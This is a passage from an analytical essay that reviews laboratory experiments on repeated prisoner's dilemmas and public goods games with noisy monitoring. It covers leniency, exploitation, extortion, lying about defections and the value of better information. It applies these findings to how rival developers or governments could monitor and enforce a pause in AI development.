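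A player in the simulations also earns the average payoff against the whole mix of opponents, whereas a developer in a two-party pause faces one rival, who may be a patient cooperator or may belong to the 14% to 23% who always defect. The gaps between tit-for-tat and its more lenient variants are small and depend on estimated shares with standard errors of up to eight percentage points, so the exact order at the top of the table is weak evidence of which strategy is best.

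One of the study's findings, that overall cooperation is higher at the ratio of 2 than at 1.5 (49% against 32% in the original data), has been replicated. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, testing one main finding from each with enough subjects to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 findings replicated, and FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this one among them. (Dreber, one of the original researchers, was also on the replication project.) The result supports the claim that the gains from cooperation matter under noise, but the replication did not test how lenient players were, whether leniency raised their earnings, or what happened at lower error rates.

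### When the signal is wrong

False alarms about an AI pause are observation errors, which the Harvard experiment did not include. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, put the noise in the signal instead of the action. The figures here are from the 2015 working paper of the same title. At New York University, 206 subjects played games that continued after each round with probability 0.9, for an average of about ten rounds. Some saw their partner's true action, and the rest saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Subjects saw both players' signals under public monitoring but only their own under private monitoring.

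The researchers kept the expected payoffs the same in all three treatments, which Fudenberg and colleagues had not done when they changed the error rate. In the noisy treatments, a subject's points depended only on the subject's own action and the signal, so the points gave no further information about what the partner had done. But this also meant that a false bad signal left a cooperating player with 8 points for the round instead of 46, whereas a false alarm about a pause does no harm by itself. If anything, the experiment gave people more reason to be angry about a false signal than a real pause would.

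| Last four games | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation, all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Players with forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Cooperation was significantly higher under noisy public monitoring than under perfect monitoring, and the same under noisy private monitoring. The private monitoring result is more surprising because, in theory, cooperation there requires finely tuned random strategies that nobody would expect students to work out.

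Leniency is a large part of the explanation. If both players use grim trigger under public monitoring, with two signals that are each wrong 10% of the time, there is a 19% chance in every round that at least one signal is false and ends cooperation for good. The players then keep only 37% of the gains from full cooperation. Real players were markedly more likely to keep cooperating after a first bad signal when they knew it might be false, and the 2019 article concludes that such changes in strategy offset some of the efficiency loss from noise. The evidence for this adaptation is better in the players' recorded choices, where the difference from perfect monitoring is statistically significant, than in the estimated strategies, where the rise from 33% to 51% is not.

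About a fifth of the players under private monitoring seem to have cooperated as long as a running tally of signals was not negative. The tally rose by one for each good signal and fell by one for each bad signal, within limits of plus and minus two. This is a small-scale version of the review strategies in the previous section. It lets a record of good behaviour offset an occasional bad signal, and an agency monitoring a pause could easily keep a similar tally.

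For these payoffs and a 90% accurate signal, the formula requires a retaliation intensity of 0.37, but the average player's intensity was only 0.30 under private monitoring and 0.25 under public monitoring. These figures measure the response to the latest signal alone, and some players were also responding to earlier signals. Even so, it seems that a calculating opponent would often have had little to fear from defecting, and that cooperation survived partly because few opponents were so calculating.

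Without noise, cooperation was 78% at Harvard and 46% in New York, although the benefit-to-cost ratios were almost the same (4 and 3.8). The payoffs in New York included a random element even under perfect monitoring, and the subjects and the number of games also differed. The low baseline in New York left less cooperation for noise to reduce. In both experiments, people became more lenient when bad signals could be mistakes, and an error rate of 6% to 10% did no measurable harm to cooperation. At an error rate of 12.5%, in the Harvard experiment, leniency was still high but no longer enough to protect cooperation.

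### Does it help if both sides see the same signals?

In the New York experiment, public monitoring produced 12 percentage points more cooperation than private monitoring, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Private Monitoring Revisited* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) compared perfect, public and private monitoring at several payoffs to find out when a shared history of signals matters. Public signals led to more cooperation than private ones only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was low. In those games, strategies under public monitoring were also more lenient and more forgiving. The New York experiment had a high ratio, which may be why it found no clear gain from public monitoring.

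For a pause, this suggests that a joint inspectorate that reports to both sides is most useful when each side is only slightly better off pausing. When both clearly benefit from mutual restraint, they may do nearly as well relying on their own intelligence gathering.

More informative signals do not always raise cooperation, because people adjust their leniency to the information they have. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave some subjects private signals whose correlation depended on what both players had done. In theory, players can use this correlation to sustain cooperation, and many subjects adopted strategies that took it into account. Yet they cooperated no more than subjects with independent signals, who made up for having less information by being more lenient.

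Regular communication seems to help more. In a working paper, Fehrler (University of Konstanz) and a co-author let subjects talk to each other under perfect, public and private monitoring. Talking made outcomes more efficient in all three. But when the signals were noisy, cooperation was stable only if the players could talk before every round, not just at the start. They used these exchanges to share their private signals, and their play became more lenient and more forgiving. A standing channel for two governments to compare what they have seen would work similarly if each is willing to tell the other what its intelligence shows.

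## What does leniency cost if a rival exploits it?

Most of the lenient players in these experiments met partners who were not trying to exploit them. A rival in a pause may try to, and it can read the response rule if a law or treaty sets it out. Tit-for-two-tats is especially easy to exploit, because a rival that races in odd rounds and pauses in even ones never produces two bad signals in a row.

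With the Harvard payoffs at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 and no noise, the rival gets 8 points in odd rounds and the lenient side loses 2. In even rounds both get 6. The rival averages 7 points per round, one more than if it complied, and the lenient side averages 2, four fewer than if the rival complied.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pause | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each | 6 each |
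| Rival races every other round: rival's average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Rival races every other round: lenient side's average | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both always race | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

When the ratio is 1.5, the lenient side does worse than it would with no pause. At 2, it does equally well either way. Above 2, it is still better off than with no pause, so it has a reason to tolerate the cheating even after discovering it.

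Better monitoring does not help here, so a party that ignores every isolated alarm wastes much of the money it spends on accurate signals. Suppose A's signals about the rival have accuracy p and independent errors. The alternating rival violates in one of any two consecutive rounds and complies in the other, so both rounds look bad with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% at p = 0.9 but only 1% at p = 0.99. A catches the rival only when a false alarm falls next to a true one, and better monitoring makes false alarms rarer. At the ratio of 4, alternating earns the rival 0.36 points a round more than complying when p = 0.9, and 0.92 more when p = 0.99.

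Fudenberg and colleagues found the same weakness in their noisy game. If everyone else plays tit-for-two-tats, a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting does better than the rest at all four benefit-to-cost ratios. The immediate gain from defecting exceeds the expected loss from punishment, because punishment lasts only one round and a first defection does not make it much more likely.

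### Why so few students took advantage

Exploitation gained much less against the mix of strategies that the Harvard players used. The researchers calculated earnings for strategies that defect in the first round and then follow a lenient rule. At the ratio of 4, defecting once and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.73 points a game, compared with 29.67 for the best strategy the players used. The best such exploitative strategy would have earned 14.87 compared with 14.72 at the ratio of 2.5, and 9.54 compared with 9.03 at the ratio of 2. Constant defection did best at the ratio of 1.5, but at 4 it did far worse than cooperating.

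One would expect small gains from strategies that cheat about once in eight rounds against a mix of strict and lenient opponents. A student could not tell in advance which kind of partner they would face. In a pause between two parties with published rules, the rival knows which kind it faces and can cheat as often as the rule allows.

Almost nobody used the profitable exploitative strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these strategies don't fit people's intuitions about how to cooperate, and that the gains were too small for players to discover in the time they had. They add that with earnings so close, people might reasonably prefer to cooperate. These reasons would apply much less to a well-resourced rival. The students averaged 1.3 seconds per decision and met about 11 partners each. A government could have analysts study a single opponent's rule for months, and the prize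 would be much larger than a few cents. It might still hold back because a secret training run involves many people, any of whom could expose it, but that restraint, unlike the students', depends on how good the monitoring is.

Computer tournaments suggest that a rival that searches systematically for the best reply to a lenient rule is likely to find one. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran a contest from around 1980 in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had 63 programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat won the original and still wins most reruns. But when they enlarged the field to 272 programs, strategies that earlier researchers had trained by machine learning took most of the top places. These strategies cooperate closely with each other but not with lower-ranked programs, and they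 appear to owe part of their success to exploiting weaker ones. In a rerun of the original field with 1% of moves reversed at random, the winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than the average of 65%, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70% of the time and fell behind.

### Using noise as cover

Some of the Harvard players did exploit the noise, though the estimated strategies hardly show it. Players could describe their play after the session, and Fudenberg and colleagues printed the answers. At least half a dozen people wrote that they defected on purpose and hoped their partner would blame an accident. One, at the error rate of 1/16, cooperated for a few rounds and then defected "to make it seem as though the computer randomly chose". Another did this about every fourth round, and went back to defecting for good only if the partner retaliated twice. A third cooperated at first so that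 later defections would look like errors.

These self-reports were optional and may be misremembered, and they don't show how common the practice was. But the method for estimating strategies was poorly suited to detecting it. None of the 20 candidate strategies involved cooperating for several rounds and then defecting once. The method would probably have classified a player who did this as a lenient cooperator who made mistakes, and about one choice in ten did not fit the player's estimated strategy. The finding that almost nobody exploited leniency is therefore best supported for the strategies tested.

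Arechar and colleagues measured this kind of deception directly in an experiment on stated intentions, with 312 people in Nottingham, an error rate of 1/8 and ratios of 1.5 and 2. In the sessions with messages, the partner saw a player's actual move and stated intention at the same time. When players defected but said they had meant to cooperate, the researchers knew whether it was an accident or a lie, but the partner did not.

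Most were lies. Only 24% of these defections were real accidents at the ratio of 2, and only 8% at 1.5. The first time players deliberately defected in a game, they lied about it roughly half the time. Even so, the excuse worked:

| Share of partners who cooperated next | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, then a defection the player admitted | 14% | 29% |
| Cooperation, then a defection the player called an accident | 31% | 52% |
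| Two defections in a row, both called accidents | 7% | 16% |

People gave the benefit of the doubt once and then largely withdrew it. At the ratio of 1.5, that was enough to give liars an advantage. An estimated one in five players always defected while claiming to cooperate, and they earned 0.39 points a round, compared with 0.26 for players who always defected and admitted it, and 0.25 and 0.21 for the two lenient strategies. At the ratio of 2, where cooperation is worth more, lying did about as well as honest cooperation. The constant liars earned 0.99 points a round and the lenient players 0.84 and 0.94, but there were only about five constant liars, and the researchers' simulations put the lenient strategies slightly ahead, at 1.14 against 1.09.

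A denial would be even less reliable in a pause. The Nottingham players chose their statements before anyone had accused them, and they admitted about 60% of their deliberate defections. A developer accused because of a power reading will say it complied, whether or not it did.

### When the victim does best to put up with it

When the ratio is 4, the alternating rival leaves the lenient side with 2 points a round, which is better than the zero it would get by ending the pause. A rival that understands this doesn't need to hide its cheating. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described what they called zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. An extortionate strategy of this kind ensures that whenever the victim gains by cooperating, the extortioner gains several times as much.

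In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) had 64 students each play 500 rounds against what they knew was a computer. There was no noise. Each side got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one side defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Half the students faced an extortionate program that never cooperated right after the student had defected. After the student had cooperated, the program cooperated 69% of the time if it had also cooperated in that round, and 54% of the time if it had defected. A student who always cooperates against this program gets about 1.9 points a round, while the program gets 3.7. This is unfair, but it is the best the student can do, and nearly twice the payoff from mutual defection.

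The other students played against a generous program that always cooperated after they had cooperated. After they defected, it still cooperated 18% of the time if it had cooperated in that round, and 36% of the time if it had defected too.

| Average per round | Program's points | Student's points | Student's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate program | 2.94 | 1.70 | 68% |
| Generous program | 2.26 | 2.75 | 65% |

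Students gave in to extortion, and their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Half of these programs averaged more than the 3 points available from constant mutual cooperation. The generous program averaged well below 3. Its opponents had nothing to gain by defecting in the long run and would have earned the full 3 points by always cooperating, but many were slow to learn this. Leniency can thus lower a player's score even when cheating is against the rival's own long-run interest.

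An earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues had the opposite result. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), which reanalyses the data, reports that each subject played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. According to Xu and colleagues, the generous programs earned more, and people cooperated only half as often with the extortionate ones. Those subjects did not know that they were playing a computer. They may have punished what they took to be an unfair person, or they may have had too few rounds to learn that they would earn more by giving in. Xu and colleagues changed both the number of rounds and what subjects knew about their opponent, so comparing the experiments can't separate the two explanations. If anger is the main explanation, a government's readiness to retaliate even when doing so hurts it too protects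 it from extortion, and advisers who look only at the next round's payoff would weaken that protection.

Imperfect signals make extortion harder but don't rule it out. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014), a theoretical analysis, finds that a player can still enforce a linear relation between the two payoffs when players misperceive each other's moves. But even low levels of noise eliminate the strategies it classes as strong extortion.

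### Safeguards that keep some leniency

One remedy is to make leniency unpredictable, as in generous tit-for-tat, so that a rival cannot time its cheating to avoid a response. At the ratio of 4 and p = 0.9, a party would need to retaliate after only about 31% of alarms to deter the alternating rival, which tit-for-two-tats fails to deter. This figure leaves aside the chance that the game ends. However, an honest rival would face mistaken retaliation in about 3% of rounds, compared with 1% under tit-for-two-tats, not counting any feud that follows. At the ratio of 1.5, the party would have to retaliate after 83% of alarms, which leaves little leniency. Ministers may also find it hard to explain that they decided at random whether to end a pause.

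A cap on tolerated alarms limits the total loss instead. Suppose A lets three alarms pass over the whole life of the pause and treats the fourth as a breach. The alternating rival sets off an alarm every two rounds on average, so its fourth comes after about eight rounds and four violations. But false alarms also use up an honest rival's allowance. The fourth false alarm comes after an average of 40 rounds at p = 0.9, a little over three years if a round is a month, and after 400 rounds at p = 0.99. A lifetime cap is therefore practical only with very accurate monitoring, and a rival that knows the cap can still work out how many violations it can probably get away with.

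Counting alarms over a longer window avoids this steady depletion. Suppose A reviews each block of ten rounds and responds only if it contains four or more alarms. Assume also that p = 0.9 and errors are independent. The last two columns show roughly how many rounds of mutual racing A must threaten after a failed review to cancel the rival's gain, again ignoring the chance that the game ends.

| Violations in ten rounds | Chance of failing the review | Punishment needed, ratio of 4 | Punishment needed, ratio of 1.5 |
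|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | none | none |
| 1 | 4.9% | 9 rounds | 56 rounds |
| 2 | 16% | 5 rounds | 27 rounds |
| 5 | 95% | 2 rounds | 11 rounds |

The review catches the alternating rival almost every time. Occasional cheating is harder to deter because one violation raises the risk of failing the review by less than four percentage points, so the punishment has to be long. If both sides run such reviews at the ratio of 4 and punish for ten rounds, two honest parties lose only about 2.5% of their rounds to false alarms. At 1.5, with 56 rounds of punishment, they lose about an eighth. As with any review strategy, A also responds more slowly, which matters much more if the rival's lead cannot be recovered.

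Otto Borufsen's entry in Axelrod's tournament normally played much like tit-for-tat, with extra steps for escaping feuds, but every 25 moves it checked how often the opponent had cooperated. If the opponent looked random or mostly uncooperative, it switched to defecting. It came third in the original contest. Knight and colleagues found that it beat tit-for-tat when 1% of moves went wrong, and that in a field of 272 without noise, it placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. The steps for escaping feuds may explain some of this success, so the results support the whole design more than the periodic check alone. Matches averaged about 150 moves, long enough for several checks. In the much shorter Harvard games, Fudenberg and colleagues looked for players who stopped cooperating once their partner's share of defections passed a threshold, but found no significant number of them.

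The last option is to punish for longer once a lenient rule has been triggered. A modest increase lowers earnings very little, if at all. In the Harvard simulations, retaliating for two rounds instead of one after two consecutive defections raised earnings at the three lower ratios, for example from 8.69 to 8.89 at the ratio of 2. At the ratio of 4, it lowered them only from 29.67 to 29.62. Without noise, though, the alternating rival never defects twice in a row, so it never triggers the punishment, however long it is.

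With noise, a severe enough punishment can deter a rival from exploiting leniency. Consider a two-strike version of grim trigger, in which both players defect for good once two rounds in a row each contain a defection by either side. At the ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, a player who opens with a deliberate defection expects 32.89 points instead of 34.14, because any accident in the next round would end cooperation permanently. Without errors, that risk disappears and the same move raises the player's total from 48 to 50. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that this rule is an equilibrium at the ratio of 4 only when the error rate is between about 3% and 28%. At lower error rates, a rival can defect once with little risk that an accident in the next round will trigger the punishment. At the ratios of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, a player gains by cheating even at the error rate of 1/8.

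The rule also eventually ends cooperation between two players who always mean to cooperate, after about 22 rounds at an error rate of 1/8 and 76 at 1/16. It requires a record that both sides can see, because either side's defections count. For a long pause with substantial mutual gains, a review over several rounds followed by a long but finite punishment loses less. When the gains are small, none of these safeguards allows much leniency at 90% accuracy.

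## Does more accurate monitoring raise cooperation in experiments?

Parties that cannot risk much leniency when signals are 90% accurate could improve their monitoring instead. Researchers have tested the effect of better monitoring by giving some groups of players more accurate information than others. Cooperation usually rose when the original information was poor, but mostly stayed the same when signals were already 90% accurate.

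### Raising the noise in steps

Kandori showed that better signals expand what players can achieve, but not by how much. For one game, Aoyagi and Fréchette calculated the most that two players using the same strategy could earn in equilibrium at each level of noise, and compared it with what people earned. They had 240 students at Ohio State University play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round. Each player got 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected, while a lone defector got 28 and left the partner with 15. In most groups, the players could not see each other's actions. Instead, both saw the same number, which was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if only one had and 16 if neither had, plus a random error. The average size of the error was 0, 1, 4 or 10, depending on the group. Another group got no signal.

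These noise levels can be converted into rough accuracies. Suppose a player has cooperated and takes any number below 19 as a sign that the partner defected. That player will be right 82% of the time when the average error is 1, 61% of the time when it is 4 and 55% when it is 10. The table measures earnings on a scale where 0 is mutual defection and 1 is mutual cooperation. (A pair in which only one player cooperates still gets 0.61, so these figures run a little above the cooperation rate.)

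| Average error | Approximate accuracy | Theoretical maximum | Share of the gain realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 61% | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 55% | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | 50% | 0 | 0.270 |

Every reduction in noise raised earnings by a statistically significant amount, but the first improvements raised them the most. Increasing accuracy from 55% to 61% added 0.23 to earnings, while increasing it from 61% to 100% added only 0.15.

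The theoretical maximum comes from a rule under which both players cooperate until the number falls below some trigger and then defect for good. Against a cooperating partner, a player gets 9 points more than under mutual defection by cooperating and 12 more by defecting, which is a gain of a third. A trigger can therefore deter defection only if defecting makes a number below it more than a third more likely. When the average error is 1, defecting makes a very low number 7.4 times as likely, so the players can set the trigger low enough that it goes off only about once in 160 rounds when both cooperate. When the average error is 4, defecting makes a very low number only 1.65 times as likely, and a trigger strict enough to deter defection goes off by mistake about once in nine rounds. When the average error is 10, defecting makes a very low number only 1.22 times as likely, which is too small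 an increase for any trigger to deter defection.

The students earned less than the maximum when noise was low and more when it was high. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both results, because mistakes can only reduce cooperation when the best strategy is nearly always to cooperate, and can only increase it when the best strategy is to defect. The students were also more forgiving than the strategy that yields the maximum. At all but one noise level, the strategy that best fit their choices was to cooperate whenever the latest number was above a fixed threshold, so a single number above it was enough to restore cooperation.

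Some of the cooperation at high noise did not depend on monitoring. In a comparison group, players changed partners after every round and so had no future cooperation to protect, yet they realised 0.418 of the gain. That is not significantly different from the 0.467 that fixed partners realised with the noisiest signal. With these payoffs, many students were willing to cooperate with a stranger. Developers in an expensive race may be less willing, and if so, they would cooperate less under very poor monitoring than the Ohio students did.

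All the groups started at about the same level and had separated by the third game. Earnings then tended to rise with experience at the three lower noise levels and to fall in the other groups. By the last game, 85% of players opened by cooperating where cooperation is possible in theory, compared with 41% where it is not. A pause that holds for its first few months may therefore be only weak evidence that its monitoring is good enough.

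### Why poor signals made cheating pay

Earning more than the theoretical maximum is risky because it means at least some players could have gained by defecting. Kayaba and colleagues measured this risk more directly. They gave 224 students in Tokyo private signals about their partners, which were 90% accurate for half the students and 70% accurate for the rest. Each student played five games that lasted 30 rounds on average.

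| | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation in the first round | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Retaliation intensity | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| Retaliation intensity required by theory | 0.235 | 0.47 |

The extra false alarms explain only a small part of the 25-point difference in cooperation. If the students with poor signals had responded to each signal as the others did, their cooperation would have settled at about 78%. The other 19 points or so were lost because they cooperated less after both kinds of signal.

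They had good reason to. In units where mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, cooperating cost a player 0.222. What it brought back was the increase in the partner's cooperation in the next round, multiplied by what that cooperation was worth. From the earlier formula, this is δ(2p − 1)w(1 + g):

- At p = 0.9, it was 0.967 × 0.8 × 0.365 × 1.222, or about 0.345.
- At p = 0.7, it was 0.967 × 0.4 × 0.289 × 1.222, or about 0.137.

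In the points that the students saw, a player gave up 10 by cooperating and got back about 15.5 when signals were more accurate, but only about 6 when they were less accurate. Over a long game against an opponent who behaved like the average student, a player with the more accurate signals would have earned about 0.86 per round by always cooperating and 0.73 by always defecting. With the less accurate signals, always defecting would have earned more, at 0.64 per round compared with 0.56 for always cooperating.

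The calculation leaves out any response that lasts beyond the next round. If many students had punished for longer, cheating would have been less profitable than it looks. But Kayaba and colleagues estimate that only about 13% of students with poor signals used strategies with long punishments. Among students whose strategies depended only on the latest signal, retaliation intensity was 0.274, still far below 0.47.

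According to the theory, players should retaliate twice as strongly at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.9, but the students retaliated slightly less. They also didn't wait for more evidence when signals were less accurate. The estimated share of strategies that waited for several bad signals was 21% at p = 0.7 and 37.5% at p = 0.9. Kayaba and colleagues conclude that people have motives for retaliating other than maximising their payoffs. One plausible motive is fairness, since people naturally hesitate to punish someone based on a signal that is wrong 30% of the time. But a rival that can count on this hesitation has less reason to comply.

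Players in other experiments also responded less to noisier signals. In Ohio, the estimated weight players gave each point of the signal fell from 0.50 with no noise to 0.27, 0.05 and 0.005 as the noise increased. Some of this drop is sensible, since each point is less informative when the signal is noisier. Aoyagi and colleagues found that their New York players responded more strongly to perfect information than to noisy signals, and they describe a similar result from an earlier Tokyo experiment with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6.

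Better monitoring therefore raised cooperation more in the Tokyo experiment than the theory predicts. Raising accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 should have added about 14 percentage points to long-run cooperation if players used generous tit-for-tat at the required intensity, but it added 25. The minimum useful accuracy was also higher than the theoretical 59%, which assumes that players retaliate after every bad signal. Given how the students with poor signals actually retaliated, cooperating would have broken even only if signals had been right about 83% of the time. A government whose officials are reluctant to act on weak evidence needs monitoring that is more accurate than the theoretical minimum.

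Even with poor signals, students cooperated 60% of the time, and their behaviour changed little over the last three games. By the end, each student had made about 150 decisions without learning to exploit the others fully. A rival's analysts, however, could do the calculation above before the pause began.

### Knowing whether a defection was intended

Monitoring can provide information about what a rival intended as well as what it did. In their follow-up to the Harvard games, Rand and colleagues showed 84 new players what their partners had meant to do, while one move in eight still went wrong.

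| Overall cooperation | Benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5 | Benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, intention hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Accidents, intention shown | 60% | 75% |
| No accidents | 49% | 78% |

Cooperation was significantly higher when players could see their partner's intentions than when those intentions were hidden. The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a partner's intention and action differed, players' next moves matched the intention 82% of the time.

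At the ratio of 1.5, showing intentions changed which strategy earned the most points. With intentions hidden, always defecting earned 3.7 points a game against the estimated mix of opponents, and the best cooperative strategy earned 3.0. With intentions shown, always defecting earned 4.1, while a version of tit-for-tat that copied the partner's last intention earned 5.5. This agrees with the theory, which allows a cooperative equilibrium at that ratio only if players can see intentions.

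The information also raised cooperation more where the temptation to defect was stronger, by 28 percentage points at the ratio of 1.5 compared with 16 at the ratio of 4. *Private Monitoring Revisited* similarly found that sharing signals helped only when the ratio was low. Leniency is least viable at these low ratios. Better evidence about each other would therefore help two developers most when each would gain only slightly from a pause.

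Information about intentions partly replaced leniency. At the ratio of 4, players let 66% of first defections pass when intentions were hidden, but 55% of first intended defections when intentions were shown. Players had less reason to give a partner the benefit of the doubt when they knew the defection was intended. In Tokyo, by contrast, players with more accurate signals cooperated more often after a bad one. Better information can therefore either increase leniency or replace it, depending on what it reveals. More reliable signals make it safer to overlook some alarms, while proof of intent shows which violations to excuse.

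At the ratio of 1.5, an estimated 15% of players still used a strategy that treated an accidental defection as deliberate. At the ratio of 4, about 19% excused a partner who had meant to defect but cooperated by accident. Rand and colleagues suggest that players at the lower ratio may have disliked falling behind, or may have feared that a partner who had defected by accident would expect punishment and defect again.

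One weakness of the comparison is that the players who saw intentions took part in later sessions than those who did not, although the laboratory and recruitment procedure were the same. Another is that players knew the computer's report of an intention was always correct. The nearest equivalent to such a report at an AI developer is a record of who approved a training run and for what purpose, which may be incomplete or written to mislead. Embedded evaluators could read these records, but satellite images and electricity readings would not reveal them.

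In an AI pause, correcting false evidence may matter as much as explaining real accidents. Aoyagi and Fréchette describe an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002) in which the experimenters occasionally falsified the payoffs that players saw. Players cooperated less if nobody later told them which payoffs were false. An inspectorate that can clear a rival some weeks after an alarm may therefore still help.

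### When better information brought no gain

Some experiments found no benefit from better information. In New York, players cooperated in 46% of rounds both with perfect information and with private signals that were wrong 10% of the time. But *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Evans and Sesmero, 2022) found a large effect in a game of similar length. Its 80 subjects at Purdue University cooperated in 68% of rounds without noise and 40% with it.

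The two experiments created noise in different ways. Players in New York got a signal whose error rate they knew. Players at Purdue had to infer their partner's action from their own payoff, after a computer had added a random amount between −24 and 24. Before that addition, a player who cooperated got 48 points if the partner also cooperated and 13 if the partner defected, so a final payoff between 24 and 37 could mean either. About 27% of payoffs fell in ambiguous ranges like this one, where players misjudged their partner's action about a third of the time.

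They also misjudged their partner in about 8% of the cases where the payoff left no doubt. These cases were much more common, so they account for roughly two-fifths of all mistakes. The people monitoring a pause will also have to interpret evidence without knowing how often it misleads. Agreeing in advance on what each kind of evidence would prove could provide part of the benefit of better monitoring, and it is much cheaper than collecting more evidence.

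In the Purdue experiment, cooperation began at about 60% both with and without noisy payoffs. By the last three games it was 68% without noise and 37% with it, and always defecting had become the most common strategy among players with noisy payoffs. Only 36 people, in three sessions, played with noise. They also had to set cut-off values for a second signal about the partner's payoff, and this harder task may explain some of the difference.

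Differences in initial accuracy seem to explain much of the disagreement between experiments. Better monitoring raised cooperation by 25 percentage points in Tokyo, where accuracy started at 70%, and by 28 points at Purdue, where it started at about 85% (judging by the players' stated beliefs). It did not raise cooperation in New York, where accuracy started at 90%, and at Harvard the gains stopped once the error rate had fallen to one in 16. Apparently people's leniency can make up for one wrong signal in ten, but not for three in ten. The payoffs, the type of error and the length of the games also differed, so 90% is only a rough guide to where the gains stop.

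The estimate may also be too low for a long pause. In Dvorak and Fehrler's *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2024), players could talk before the game. With noisy signals, cooperation started very high and then declined steadily, according to their later paper with Bao. An average over ten rounds hides much of this kind of decline, which could continue for years in a pause.

Faster information may matter less than more accurate information. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that Cason and Khan (1999) compared immediate with delayed but perfect information about group members' contributions to a common fund, and found no significant difference in how much members contributed. However, participants could not build up a lead during the delay, as an AI developer could.

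Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, also found no gain from better information, partly because the students without it were more lenient. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time, and both players in a pair saw both signals. For some pairs, the two signals always matched if the players had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. A lone defection produced a mismatch 68% of the time. In theory, this information made full cooperation possible, while the other pairs, whose signals had independent errors, could not sustain any.

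More than half of the students who had this alarm used it, and most of those followed a form of grim trigger, in which a single mismatch ended cooperation for good. The alarm was never false, but people sometimes defect, and this rule gave them no way to restore cooperation. A party that has near-perfect detection but tolerates no violations could lose most of the benefit of that detection, because one real violation, even a small or unauthorised one, would end the pause.

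## Do people buy better information before they punish, and does it pay?

In the experiments discussed so far, the researchers supplied better information for free. A party to a pause has to decide whether that information is worth buying, and a few experiments have players make the same decision. Most use a public goods game, in which each member of a group chooses how much money to put into a common fund. Each point contributed returns more than a point to the group as a whole but less than a point to the contributor, so each member gains by leaving the contributing to others. Members then see what the others seem to have contributed and can spend money to fine them. A fine targets one member, whereas a return to racing ends the cooperation. But both impose losses on each side, and both do harm if the evidence is wrong.

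### Punishing without a chance to check

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), 192 people in Bonn played ten rounds in groups of four. Each member received 20 points a round, and every point contributed gave 0.4 points to each of the four members. Spending one point on a fine took three points from its target. Signals about contributions were right in 100%, 90% or 50% of cases, depending on the treatment, and otherwise showed a random wrong number. Because there were 21 possible contributions, even a signal that was right half the time could be used to distinguish a full contributor from a complete free rider about 74% of the time, which is close to the lower accuracy in the Tokyo experiment.

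| Signals correct | 100% | 90% | 50% | 50%, no fines allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to fine that members took | 12.8% | 17.5% | 25.2% | none |
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 16.8 | 16.4 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| Share of the possible gain realised | 56% | 46% | 10% | 44% |

The last row shows earnings after subtracting fines and the cost of imposing them. It is 0% if nobody contributes or fines anyone, and 100% if everybody contributes everything and nobody is fined.

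People fined each other about twice as often when half the signals were wrong as when all were right, though each fine was slightly smaller. The researchers had expected doubt to restrain them. In both this experiment and the Tokyo one, people with less accurate signals were harsher overall and distinguished less between good and bad signals. Retaliation intensity fell in Tokyo as signals got worse, which only appears to contradict the first experiment.

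Fines work only if they reach people who contribute too little. For each point that others spent on fining them, members who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 points, while the rest cut theirs by about 0.5. These reactions didn't differ measurably with the accuracy of the signals, but more of the fines fell on contributors when signals were poor.

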